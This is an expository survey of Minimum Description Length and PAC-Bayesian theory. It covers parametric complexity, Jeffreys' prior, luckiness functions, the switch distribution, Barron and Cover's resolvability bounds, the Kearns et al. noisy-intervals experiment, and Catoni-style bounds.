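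The first term is the penalty in Draper's version of BIC, and it depends only on the number of parameters and the sample size. The second also depends on the form of the models. Where the Fisher information is high, a small change in θ changes the data noticeably, so a stretch of the parameter range contains more distinguishable models than a stretch of the same length where the information is low. The integral adds up the distinguishable models over the whole range. Grünwald and Roos report that Myung and colleagues interpret the integral geometrically, as the volume of the class.

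For the coin, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the integral from 0 to 1 is exactly π. With 1,000 tosses, the first term is 3.66 bits and the second is 1.65, for a total of 5.31. Computing Shtarkov's sum directly gives 40.3, so the exact COMP is log₂ 40.3 = 5.33 bits. In COMP's sense, 1,000 tosses can distinguish about 40 coins, compared with the 32 in Rissanen's worst-case grid of 1983.

A mixture can come very close to NML if its prior is right. In a large sample, the regret of a mixture is approximately

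(k/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(θ̂) − log w(θ̂).

The last two terms generally vary with θ̂, but their sum is constant if w(θ) is proportional to √det I(θ), and the regret then has the same expansion as COMP. This w is *Jeffreys' prior*, named after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. For the coin, it gives more weight to chances of heads near 0 and 1 than to chances near ½, and the resulting probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1).

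| Code for M_1, 1,000 tosses | Total, 550 heads | Total, 540 heads | Regret, 550 heads | Regret, 1,000 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, uniform prior | 997.4 | 1,000.04 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 998.1 | 1,000.7 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| NML | 998.1 | 1,000.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The fair coin needs 1,000 bits, so every method in the table selects M_1 for 550 heads and the fair coin for 540, though the margin at 540 is very small under the uniform prior. NML switches to M_1 at 543 heads, and the ½ log n rule switches at 542. The uniform prior gives slightly shorter code lengths than NML in the middle of the range and much longer ones at the ends. Jeffreys' prior removes most of that difference, but its code length is still half a bit longer than NML's when every toss lands heads, because the approximation assumes that θ̂ stays away from 0 and 1.

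Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, make the same assumption. They show that variants of Jeffreys' prior reach the minimax regret in the limit for exponential families, which include the coin, normal and Poisson models. For other smooth classes, they also had to put some prior weight on distributions outside the class.

### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal complexity

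The integral lets MDL distinguish between classes that BIC penalises equally. De Rooij and Grünwald, in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, tested this on two classes of models for counts. The Poisson class suits the number of calls arriving in an hour, and the geometric class suits the number of failures before a first success. Each has one parameter, the mean μ. Poisson counts have variance μ, and geometric counts have variance μ(μ + 1). Poisson counts vary less, so the data determine their mean more precisely and the class contains more distinguishable models.

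If the mean μ is capped at 10, the Poisson class is 0.8 bits more complex than the geometric class. If it is capped at 1,000, the difference is 2.9 bits. BIC leaves out this difference and picks the class that fits better. In simulations with small samples, it misclassified geometric data as Poisson about four times as often as the reverse when the mean was 4, and about twenty times as often when the mean was 16.

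Zou and Roos found similar differences among Bayesian networks, which model how a set of variables depend on one another. When they estimated the integral by random sampling, networks with the same number of parameters differed systematically in complexity. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, complains that people still call (k/2) log n "the MDL principle", though modern versions go well beyond it.

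### Classes with infinite complexity

The difference between the Poisson and geometric classes keeps growing as the limit on μ rises, and with no limit both integrals are infinite. Shtarkov's sum is then infinite too, so NML does not exist. This usually happens when observations can be arbitrarily large, even for the class of normal distributions with known variance and unknown mean.

One remedy is to restrict the parameters to a bounded range. *Extendable MDL* (2013) cites the result that COMP is then finite for exponential families, provided the range is closed and stays away from the edges of the parameter space. But the range has to be chosen, and in the count experiments that choice could produce almost any bias. With a limit of 1,000 on the mean, the method overcorrected and favoured the geometric class.

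The standard remedy is now a *luckiness function* v(θ), which plays the part of a prior but need not add up to one. The complexity becomes

COMP(v) = log Σ_y max_θ p_θ(y) v(θ),

and the total code length is −log p_θ̂(data) − log v(θ̂) + COMP(v), where θ̂ now maximises p_θ(data) v(θ). For the Poisson class, one could take v(μ) = 1/(1 + μ). The integral in the expansion then becomes ∫ v(μ) √I(μ) dμ, which equals π, so COMP(v) is finite and about as large as for the coin. In exchange, the data incur a further log₂(1 + μ̂) bits, which is 2 bits for a mean of 3 and 10 bits for a mean of 1,023. The user is "lucky" if the data have a small mean, because the code is then short.

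Grünwald and Roos insist that a high value of v does not express a belief. In the regression with 100 variables, a user may favour small subsets because she hopes they will already predict fairly well, yet be almost certain that a larger subset will do better once she has more data. A Bayesian prior could not express both attitudes. Penalties that users adopted for other reasons also fit the definition. The lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, corresponds to a luckiness function that falls exponentially as that sum grows. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) also uses a luckiness function, but calls it a "prior".

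Luckiness functions make NML usable where COMP is infinite, but they remove one of its attractions, because the user again has to choose something like a prior. Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice often has a subjective element. By default, they use a constant v wherever COMP is finite. Otherwise, they set aside the first few observations and let v(θ) be the probability of those observations under θ. De Rooij and Grünwald tested a similar method, a mixture with Jeffreys' prior that starts from the second observation. Jeffreys' prior has infinite total weight for both count classes, but one observation turns it into a proper distribution. This mixture was the most dependable of the methods they tested.

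The prequential code, which seems to avoid the problem, did badly. With 30 observations, it was about seven times as likely to mistake Poisson data for geometric data as the reverse. De Rooij and Grünwald had not expected this, and traced it to the code's regret, which for one parameter is ½ log n times the ratio of the source's variance to that of the closest model in the class. Suppose the data are Poisson with a mean of 4. The Poisson class has the right variance, so its regret is the usual ½ log n. The geometric model with the same mean has a variance of 20, so the regret of the geometric class is only a fifth as large, which favours the wrong class. Later work repaired the code by making each forecast slightly more spread out than the fitted model.

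### Wallace and Dowe's objections

Wallace, who had always treated the prior as a statement of belief, did not accept the new codes. In *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), Wallace and Dowe described an observer who stands inside a circular railway track, near one side, and wants to locate a train moving at constant speed. Her measurements are more precise when the train is close, so the Fisher information is higher there, and Jeffreys' prior makes the train more likely to be on the near side. They called it "clearly rather silly" for a belief about the train to depend on where the observer stands.

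This criticism seems right if Jeffreys' prior is read as a belief. In MDL, though, the prior is a way of allocating codewords. The observer can tell more positions apart on the near side, so a code designed for equal regret everywhere must reserve more codewords for that side. The example does show that designing for equal regret can make messages longer on average. An observer who knows that the train's speed is constant could shorten her average message by using a prior spread evenly around the track.

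Wallace and Dowe's second objection is harder to answer. COMP adds up probabilities over data that did not occur, so it depends on the plan of the experiment. They describe a series of trials that is to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, whichever comes first. The hundredth success comes at trial 469. The laboratory assistant then reveals that the equipment would have broken down after 500 trials, so the true limit was 500. This changes COMP even though the data are the same. Calculated from Shtarkov's sum, COMP is about 4.8 bits with the limit of 3,000 and 4.4 with the limit of 500. Wallace and Dowe call the difference substantial, though 0.4 bits would change the decision only in a very close case. But the difference has no upper bound, since COMP rises to 5.5 bits with a limit of 300,000 and is infinite with no limit.

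A mixture with a fixed prior assigns a sequence the same probability whatever the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior changes with the stopping rule, because it is computed from the Fisher information, which depends on that rule. The user of MDL therefore has to give up either independence from the stopping rule or the guarantee of minimax regret.

Wallace and Dowe also questioned the choice of classes. Grouping polynomials by degree seems natural and makes x²³ simpler than x³², but x³² is simpler when counted by the multiplications needed to compute it, because repeated squaring takes only five. The user must choose the classes before COMP can measure their complexity.

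### Switching classes partway through

When one class contains another, even a good universal code for each can lead to poor predictions. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, published in its final form in 2012, demonstrates the problem on the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One class predicts each character from the one before it, and the other from the two before it. The larger class has many more probabilities to learn, so the smaller class predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total code length is about 40,000 bits shorter. After that the larger class predicts better, but its total code length stays longer until about character 310,000.

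A rule that compares total code lengths keeps selecting the smaller class for the 210,000 characters in between, although the larger class already predicts better. Averaging over the two classes does not help, because the class with the shorter total dominates the average. When ever larger classes are added to the list, the delay recurs each time one becomes worthwhile. These delays can slow the rate at which the predictions of MDL and BIC approach the best possible ones by a factor of up to order log n.

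Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij's solution is the *switch distribution*, which puts a prior on the moment of changing class. For two nested classes it is

p_sw(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_i q(i) · p̄_0(x_1, …, x_{i−1}) · p̄_1(x_i, …, x_n | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where q(i) is the prior probability of switching to the larger class at observation i. With q(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)), a switch at character 100,000 costs 33 bits and saves about 40,000. To choose a class, the user compares p̄_0 with p_sw instead of p̄_1.

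They proved that, when a forecaster must choose the number of bins in a histogram, the switch distribution keeps total excess log loss growing at the best possible worst-case rate. That rate is n^(1/3) for n observations from a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1. Earlier theory suggests that ordinary Bayesian averaging multiplies the loss by a further factor of (log n)^(2/3). They had not proved this, but their simulations agreed with it. Always using about n^(1/3) bins also achieves the best rate, but it keeps adding bins even when the true density is flat, whereas the switch distribution settles on one.

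This does not contradict Yang's theorem that no selection rule can be both consistent and optimal for prediction. Grünwald and Roos report that, with two nested classes, selection by the switch distribution is consistent but falls short of the optimal rate by a factor of order log log n. That factor grows so slowly that it rarely matters in practice.

### Finding the true class

If one of a finite list of classes contains the source, MDL is consistent under broad conditions, whichever of these universal codes it uses. A full proof exists for independent data and exponential families, and similar results cover many kinds of dependent data. As with BIC, the reason is that COMP grows more slowly than the evidence for a real effect, but faster than the chance gains in fit from a needlessly large class.

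Barron and colleagues give a different proof for mixtures, which also covers infinitely many classes. They merge the codes of all the wrong classes into one mixture, weighted by w_j. Typically, some property of an infinite sequence, such as the long-run share of heads, would distinguish the true class's mixture from the merged one with certainty. The true class's lead over the merged mixture then grows without limit. The merged probability is at least as large as the weighted probability of any single wrong class, so from some point on the true class beats all of them at once.

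The proof allows exceptions only on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. In the coin example, θ = ½ is such an exception for M_1. It is harmless because the smaller class M_0 contains the fair coin, and MDL correctly selects M_0. For nested exponential families, a more detailed argument removes the exceptions. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* extends the result to the switch distribution under slightly stronger conditions, again for almost all parameter values.

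These theorems do not specify how much data is enough. For any finite sample, though, the limit on how often a code can shorten random tosses also limits the risk of choosing M_1 when the coin is fair. In that case, a universal code for M_1 beats the fair-coin code by K bits or more with probability at most 2^(−K). If M_0 has free parameters of its own, this bound usually holds for only some of its models. In 2019, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen showed how to choose the code for M_0 so that the bound holds for all of them.

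## Does the shortest description predict well? First proofs and tests, 1991 to 1997

The consistency theorems do not show how well the chosen model predicts after, say, a thousand observations. In 1991 Andrew Barron and the information theorist Thomas Cover proved a bound on the error of two-part codes that holds for every sample size. In 1997 an experiment on artificial data showed that a two-part code can predict badly for thousands of observations before it improves.

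### The index of resolvability

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, studied Rissanen's two-part code in a general form. The user lists probability distributions q, perhaps from many classes, and gives each a code length L(q), so that the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. The estimator, written p̂, is the distribution on the list that gives the shortest total description of the data. If the data come from p, the *index of resolvability* is

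R_n(p) = min_q { L(q)/n + KL(p‖q) }.

The first term is the prior cost per observation. The second is the extra log loss per new observation from predicting with q instead of p. (The formula first appeared with a misplaced bracket, which Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to “Minimum Complexity Density Estimation”*, put right four months later.)

Suppose a coin has a 0.55 chance of landing heads. Predicting its tosses as if it were fair adds 0.0072 bits per toss to the log loss. Stating the bias takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n tosses, which is 0.033 bits per toss when n is 100 and 0.005 when n is 1,000. The fair-coin model therefore gives the shorter total description up to about 650 tosses, even though it is wrong, and the biased-coin model does after that.

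Barron and Cover proved that the average distance between p̂ and p is at most a constant times the index, provided the model's code length is weighted slightly more than the data's. For a source in a class with k parameters, L(q) is about (k/2) log n, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n. That is nearly as fast as when the right class is known beforehand. The source need not be on the list, but the bound is only useful if some distribution on the list is close to it.

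Distance here means the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², summed over the possible outcomes. It can be tiny even when the risk under log loss is infinite, for example when a model gives zero probability to something that happens once in a million observations. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, extend the bound to log loss for lists of models that all give probabilities close enough to the true ones. If the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to a model's probability never exceeds B in absolute value, the bound grows by a factor of at most 2 + B.

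### Why a wrong model rarely wins

The proof relies on the *no-hypercompression inequality*, which the last section used for the fair coin. It holds for any true distribution p and any q fixed before the data arrive:

P(q's code for the data is at least K bits shorter than p's) ≤ 2^(−K).

This is because any data set on which q's code is at least K bits shorter than p's has a probability under p of at most 2^(−K) times its probability under q. The probabilities of all such data sets under q add up to at most one, so their probabilities under p add up to at most 2^(−K).

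Now suppose p is on the list. Standard MDL prefers a wrong model q only if q's code for the data is at least L(q) − L(p) bits shorter than p's. The chance of that is at most 2^(L(p) − L(q)). By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most 2^(L(p)) over all the wrong models. This bound is useless because it is never below one, and it does not improve as n grows.

The argument has not yet used the fact that a wrong model falls further behind with every observation. To include it, let A be the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) over single observations x from p. A equals one if q and p are the same and is smaller otherwise. For n independent observations the average of the square root is Aⁿ, and a positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Therefore

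P(q's code is at least K bits shorter) ≤ Aⁿ · 2^(−K/2).

Suppose the user doubles the code length of every model, so that the penalty weight λ is 2. Then q is chosen over p only if K is at least 2(L(q) − L(p)), an event with probability at most Aⁿ · 2^(L(p) − L(q)). The sum of these probabilities over all models at least a given distance from the truth is now at most Aⁿ · 2^(L(p)), where A is the value for the nearest of them. This bound shrinks exponentially with n.

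For example, let p be a fair coin with a code length of 10 bits. A coin with a 0.55 chance of heads has A = 0.99875, so after 10,000 tosses Aⁿ is about 2^(−18.1). The chance that the estimator picks a coin at least that biased is then at most 2^(−8.1), or 0.4%.

Barron, Huang and colleagues give a short proof for λ = 2, from a thesis by Jonathan Li, which also covers sources that are not on the list. With L in nats, the average squared Hellinger distance is at most

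min_q { KL(p‖q) + 2L(q)/n }.

### Why the penalty weight exceeds one

With λ = 1, the same steps leave a sum of 2^(−L(q)/2) over the models. These terms are the square roots of the prior weights, and the Kraft inequality does not guarantee that their sum is finite. For example, the weights 1/(j(j+1)) for j = 1, 2, 3, ... add up to one, but the sum of their square roots is infinite.

Powers other than the square root also work. With a power η between 0 and 1, the bound on the probability becomes A_ηⁿ · 2^(−ηK), where A_η is the average of (q/p)^η. If η = 1/λ, the Kraft inequality limits the sum, so the bound shrinks exponentially with n for any λ above one. But A_η approaches one as η does, because the average of q/p under p is one for every q with the same possible outcomes. The closer λ is to one, the more data it takes to make the bound small, and at λ = 1 the bound doesn't shrink with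 n at all.

A user can keep λ = 1 if the prior weights fall quickly enough. Grünwald and Roos's condition is that the sum of w^η is finite for some η below one. The weights 1/(j(j+1)) meet it for any such η above ½. The proof does not cover Rissanen's 1983 code for whole numbers, which keeps the descriptions of large numbers short. Its weights fall only slightly faster than 1/N, so raising them to any power below one makes the sum infinite.

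The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and standard MDL eventually finds the source if it is on the list. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, which improves on Barron and Cover's rates, attributes the benefit of a larger λ to greater stability. With λ = 2, a model must shorten the description of the data by two bits for each bit used to describe the model.

### Counting mistakes

In classification, a user may care about the number of wrong labels and not about log loss. Barron proved a bound for this case too in 1991, which McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, restates. Write r(f) for the risk of a classifier f, r̂(f) for its empirical risk and L(f) for its code length in nats. The user picks the f with the smallest value of

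r̂(f) + √(L(f)/2n),

and the average risk of the chosen classifier is then at most

min_f { r(f) + √(L(f)/2n) } + √(2π/n).

The penalty is the square root of the code length per observation because the share of mistakes in a sample typically differs from the risk by something on the order of 1/√n. When the code length per observation is small, its square root is much larger. With 1,000 observations, a 10-bit classifier receives a penalty of 0.059, and the last term of the bound adds 0.079.

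Under this rule, the number of mistakes that an extra bit of code length must remove depends on the current code length and the sample size. On a sample of 1,000, the first bit must remove 19 mistakes, the eleventh about 2.9 and the 101st about 0.9. On a sample of 4,000, the eleventh bit must remove 5.7. With a two-part code that lists a classifier's mistakes as exceptions, the sample size doesn't matter. When 20% of the labels are wrong, removing one mistake shortens the list by about two bits, so an extra bit used to describe the classifier has to remove only half a mistake.

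Barron's bound limits an average over all possible samples, and its right-hand side contains the unknown risks r(f). As McAllester points out, a user therefore cannot compute it from the sample and report it as a guarantee. McAllester's 1998 bound, discussed in the next section, replaces the unknown risks with empirical ones.

For squared error, Barron could avoid the square root. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) assumes that the outcomes lie in a known interval of length b. The user minimises the average squared error plus c · L(f)/n, and the theorem requires c to exceed 5b²/3. The average squared distance from the best possible prediction is then at most seven times an index of resolvability when c = 2b², and at most two and a half times when c = 3b².

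Standard MDL with normally distributed noise of variance σ² sets c to 2σ². Outcomes in an interval of length b have variance at most b²/4, so the penalty in the theorem is more than three times as large as MDL's. Barron wrote that the smaller penalty might also work without normal noise, but that nobody had proved it.

Barron used the theorem to choose the size of a neural network with one hidden layer. With h hidden nodes and d inputs, the error of the best such network falls as C²/h, where C measures how irregular the target function is. The penalty for describing the network grows as (hd/n) log n. The best h is therefore roughly C√(n/(d log n)), and the total error is of order C√((d/n) log n). A user who does not know C can still reach this rate by letting the penalised criterion choose h. However, C can grow exponentially with d for some families of functions.

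### The noisy intervals experiment

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested how an MDL rule performs on samples of realistic size. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. They then drew points at random, gave each the label of its interval, and flipped each label with a fixed probability, the noise rate.

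Class M_k contained every function whose label changes at most k times along the line, so each class contained all the smaller ones. The experimenters compared three rules for choosing k. For every k, an algorithm found a function in M_k with the fewest possible mistakes on the sample. Such exact fitting is rarely feasible, and it ruled out poor fitting as an explanation for any difference between the rules. The experimenters knew the target, so they could also calculate each function's true error.

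**MDL.** The sender and receiver both know the points, and the sender has to convey the labels. She first states at which of the n points the function changes its label, then which labels the function gets wrong. With H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the rule minimises the approximate length per label,

H(k/n) + H(r̂).

**Guaranteed risk minimisation (GRM).** Vladimir Vapnik's rule adds to the empirical risk a margin meant to cover the worst gap between empirical risk and risk in the whole class. The version in the experiment minimises

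r̂ + (k/n)(1 + √(1 + r̂n/k)).

Vapnik's original includes a logarithmic factor, which Kearns and colleagues dropped because it made the rule uncompetitive.

**Hold-out validation.** The rule fits every class to 90% of the sample and picks the k with the fewest mistakes on the other 10%.

They found that no rule was best at every sample size up to 3,000, with a noise rate of 0.2 and results averaged over ten trials at each size.

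| Sample size | MDL | GRM | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 | Lowest error; k far too large for most of the range | Highest error; k too small | In between |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | Highest error; k still growing | Lowest error; k settles at 100 by about 1,500 | In between; k somewhat above 100 |
| Above about 2,500 | k drops to 100 and error falls sharply | About the same error as MDL | Slightly higher error; k keeps varying |

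In the first two ranges, the MDL rule chose the simplest function that matched every label in the sample, including the flipped ones. That function's true error stayed at about 20%, the noise rate. Because it also captured part of the pattern, it predicted better than GRM's simpler choice below 1,000 observations, but worse above that.

Two neighbouring points in the same interval have different labels if exactly one was flipped, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Allowing for the real boundaries, a model needs about 0.32n + 36 label changes to copy every label, or about 196 for 500 points and 676 for 2,000.

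### Why the shortest message copied the noise

At n = 2,000, a message based on the true function takes about 1.01 bits per label, slightly more than sending the labels as they are. A message based on the function that copies every label takes 0.92 bits per label. The MDL rule found the shorter description, but that description predicted badly.

The reason is that, in this code, each additional change adds fewer bits than the last. At 100 changes, one more adds 4.2 bits and removing a mistake saves 2 bits, so a change must remove more than two mistakes to shorten the message. Copying a single flipped label takes two changes and removes only one mistake, so it makes the message longer. By 600 changes, one more adds only 1.2 bits. The function still gets about 2% of the labels wrong, and removing one of these rarer mistakes saves 5.7 bits. Copying now shortens the message until no mistakes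 are left. The total length therefore has two low points, one near the true k and one where the function fits every label.

GRM's penalty never falls low enough to justify copying isolated flips. Differentiating its formula shows that each further change must remove at least 4/3 mistakes, whatever k and n are. The same penalty explains why GRM chooses few changes in small samples. With 500 points, a true interval contains about five, one of them flipped. Marking out that interval takes two changes and removes about three mistakes, or 1.5 per change, but GRM requires nearly two. Kearns and colleagues found that GRM's total was lowest at about 40 changes.

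The MDL rule's difficulty lasted longer when there was more noise. Kearns and colleagues compared the expected message lengths at the two low points. Setting those lengths equal gives the predictions below.

| Noise rate | Sample size at which MDL drops to 100 changes | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Just over 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | About 2,500 | 3,300 |
| 0.3 | Below 6,500 | 7,600 |
| 0.4 | Above 15,000 | 35,500 |

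The predictions tend to be late because they use the true function's mistakes, and the best-fitting function with 100 changes makes fewer. Without noise, all three rules quickly settled on 100 changes. Oddly, at noise rates below 0.015 with 2,500 points, flipping slightly more labels could move the MDL rule to the right class.

Changing the penalty weight did not fix either method. With λ = 1.25, the MDL rule stopped fitting noise, but it chose a constant function until the sample had nearly 2,000 points. Halving GRM's penalty improved its results in small samples, but GRM then fitted noise over a wider range of sample sizes than MDL had.

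The index of resolvability explains much of this. Treating every label as a fair coin toss gives a log loss 0.28 bits per label higher than that of the true distribution. Describing the 100 intervals takes more than 0.28 bits per label until n reaches about 2,100, so before then even the ideal trade-off favours the fair coin over the true function. Setting λ = 2, as in the short proof, would rule out copying the noise but would delay the choice of the true function until n is about 5,000.

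One artificial problem can show that such a delay is possible, even when the true distribution is among the candidates, but not how common it is. A randomly chosen target gave similar results, so the result did not depend on the equal widths. It may well depend on the code. Kearns and colleagues tested a two-part code, and a mixture over the functions in each class would give shorter messages. They called their rule "MDL-inspired" and accepted that other codes might do better. The MDL rule recovered once it had enough data, at least at noise rates up to 0.3, whereas in some later examples it never does.

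### What training error cannot reveal

Kearns and colleagues also proved a bound on the risk of any rule that chooses the complexity k using a penalty that depends only on the training error and k/n and rises with both. The bound has two parts. The first approaches the lowest risk in any class as the sample size n grows. The second is of order √((k/n) log(n/k)), so it shrinks only if the chosen k grows more slowly than n. While the MDL rule copied the noise, its k grew in proportion to n and its error stayed level.

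They then constructed two problems for any given sample size and proved that every such rule has a risk well above the best available on at least one of them.

The first problem uses the interval functions again, but the true label is 0 everywhere and some labels are flipped. The best k is zero, yet the training error falls steadily as k grows. In the second problem, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label records whether the number of ones among the first n/2 bits is odd. Class k contains the functions of this type that use only the first k bits. Until k reaches n/2, no function in the class predicts better than chance, and the training error hardly changes. At n/2, the training error and the error on new inputs both drop to zero.

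To predict well in the second problem, a rule must go all the way to n/2, which means choosing a very complex function after a long stretch without progress. The same rule will also choose a complex function in the first problem, where training error falls steadily as complexity increases, and so will fit the noise. Kearns and colleagues conceded that they had to tune the two problems to the sample size, and that such a sudden drop in error may not be typical of real data.

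Hold-out validation succeeds on both problems because it measures error on fresh points instead of inferring it from k. If it withholds a share γ of the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk exceeds that of any other reasonable rule trained on the remaining (1 − γ)n points by at most a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). In the interval experiment, it was never the best rule, but it stayed fairly close to the best at every sample size. It can fail badly when the error drops suddenly at a sample size between (1 − γ)n and n, because training then needed the withheld points.

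## PAC-Bayesian bounds: a prior that buys a guarantee, 1997 to 2007

Hold-out validation measures error on fresh points, which cannot be used for fitting. PAC-Bayesian bounds use the whole sample both to choose a model and to bound its risk. Because the chosen model may fit the sample partly by luck, the bounds include a penalty that depends on the prior. Here π again stands for the prior, and r(h) and r̂(h) stand for the risk and empirical risk of a model h. The loss on each prediction lies between 0 and 1, as 0–1 error does.

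### Sharing out the chance of failure

The first section's margin for a single model fixed in advance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the risk exceeds the empirical risk by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). A user who wants a guarantee for every model at once has a total failure probability of δ to share out among them. In 1998 McAllester noted that the prior can do the sharing, so that the guarantee for model h may fail with probability δπ(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δπ(h) and solving for t gives

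r(h) ≤ r̂(h) + √((ln 1/π(h) + ln 1/δ)/2n).

The probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities (the union bound). That sum is δ because the prior weights add up to one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every model on the list, including the one the user picks after seeing the data.

The Kraft inequality limits short codewords in the same way. A model with a 10-bit codeword receives 1/1,024 of the failure probability. At δ = 0.05, its own guarantee can fail on at most one sample in 20,480, which requires a margin of 0.070 when n is 1,000.

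McAllester advises giving high weight to models that seem likely to fit well, because a poor prior makes the bound looser but never invalid. The bound also holds for a model found by a hurried search, even if a better one exists.

Langford uses a simple example to show how choosing a model on the same data used to estimate its risk widens the confidence interval. A rule that always predicts a dry day is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are a test set, a 90% confidence interval for the rule's risk runs from 0.30 to 0.47. If the user picked the rule after looking at those days, from a list on which it had a prior weight of 0.1, the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.51. Both intervals use the exact binomial distribution, which gives narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality.

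Langford also computed such bounds for decision trees on standard data sets, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made while growing it. The bounds were never vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets they were tighter than a test-set bound that required holding back 20% of the data.

### From single models to regions

The countable bound fails for models with continuous parameters because a prior density gives every value of θ a probability of zero, which makes its penalty infinite. Rissanen solved this by rounding the parameters. PAC-Bayesian theory solves it by applying the guarantee to a region of models, which can have positive prior probability.

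*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) built on the physicist David MacKay's suggestion that models with high Bayesian evidence, the prior-weighted average probability of the data, also predict well on new data. In his slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor describes the result as the first formal link between evidence and error on new data. For classifiers that predict every label with certainty, the evidence is the prior weight of the *version space*, the set of classifiers that make no mistakes on the sample. The paper bounds the error using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, and the bound also depends on the number of dimensions.

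McAllester's 1998 paper also considered a predictor that draws a model at random from any set U of models, with probabilities proportional to the prior π. The penalty depends on ln 1/π(U), so a large set of good models is penalised less than any one of its members. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the guarantee to every posterior ρ, with the penalty KL(ρ‖π), which equals ln 1/π(U) when ρ is the prior restricted to U.

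### The change of measure

Write r(ρ) and r̂(ρ) for the average risk and average empirical risk of models drawn from ρ. The shortest proof, which Alquier takes from work by the statistician Olivier Catoni, starts with the function

f(h) = β(r(h) − r̂(h)),

where β is a positive number fixed in advance. This function is large for models that look much better on the sample than they are.

For any one model, the average of e^f over all possible samples is at most e^(β²/8n), by the same argument that proves Hoeffding's inequality. The limit still holds after averaging over models drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the two averages can be taken in either order. So E_π[e^f], the prior average for a given sample, is itself at most e^(β²/8n) when averaged over samples. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability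 at least 1 − δ, therefore,

E_π[e^f] ≤ e^(β²/8n)/δ.

The next step moves from the prior to the posterior, and gives the technique its name. For every function f and every distribution ρ,

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f].

The right side minus the left is the divergence of ρ from the distribution proportional to π·e^f, and a divergence is never negative. In words, only a small share of the prior can sit on models that look much better than they are, so a posterior that concentrates on them must have a large divergence from the prior. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by β gives

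r(ρ) ≤ r̂(ρ) + β/8n + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln 1/δ)/β.

This holds for all ρ at once, so the user may choose ρ after seeing the data.

Other functions f give other bounds by the same argument. In the table, KL means KL(ρ‖π), and kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the divergence between two coins with chances of heads q and p. The last column gives the bound on r(ρ) for an empirical risk of 0.12, a divergence of 10 bits, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The first and last rows use the best β for this case.

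| f(h) | Limit on the average of e^f | Resulting bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| β(r − r̂) | e^(β²/8n) | r(ρ) ≤ r̂(ρ) + β/8n + (KL + ln 1/δ)/β | 0.190 |
| (2n − 1)(r − r̂)² | 4n | r(ρ) ≤ r̂(ρ) + √((KL + ln 1/δ + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1)) | 0.217 |
| n·kl(r̂, r) | 2√n | kl(r̂(ρ), r(ρ)) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n | 0.181 |
| β(Φ(r) − r̂) | 1 | r(ρ) ≤ (1 − exp(−(βr̂(ρ) + KL + ln 1/δ)/n))/(1 − exp(−β/n)) | 0.171 |

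The second row is McAllester's theorem in its 2003 form, which he credits partly to a suggestion by Robert Schapire. If ρ puts all its weight on one model, KL equals ln 1/π(h), and the theorem gives almost the same bound as the countable case. The extra ln n + 2 allows the bound to cover every possible ρ.

Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the third form in 2001. It is tighter because, unlike a squared difference, it accounts for the fact that an error count varies less from sample to sample when the error rate is near 0 or 1. The gain is largest when the models drawn from ρ make no mistakes on the sample. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the upper bound on the risk is then 0.014 in the third row and 0.070 in the first.

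Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) reduced the extra term from ln(2n) to ln(2√n). At n = 10,000, this lowered the failure probability of a given bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer also proved that for 0–1 error the average of e^f in this row is at least √n, so removing the term would take a completely different proof.

The last row comes from Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). The function Φ(p) = −(n/β) ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β/n))) makes the average of e^f exactly one for 0–1 error, so that step adds no slack. For a single fixed classifier with an empirical risk of 0.2, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, Catoni's bound is 0.240, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality.

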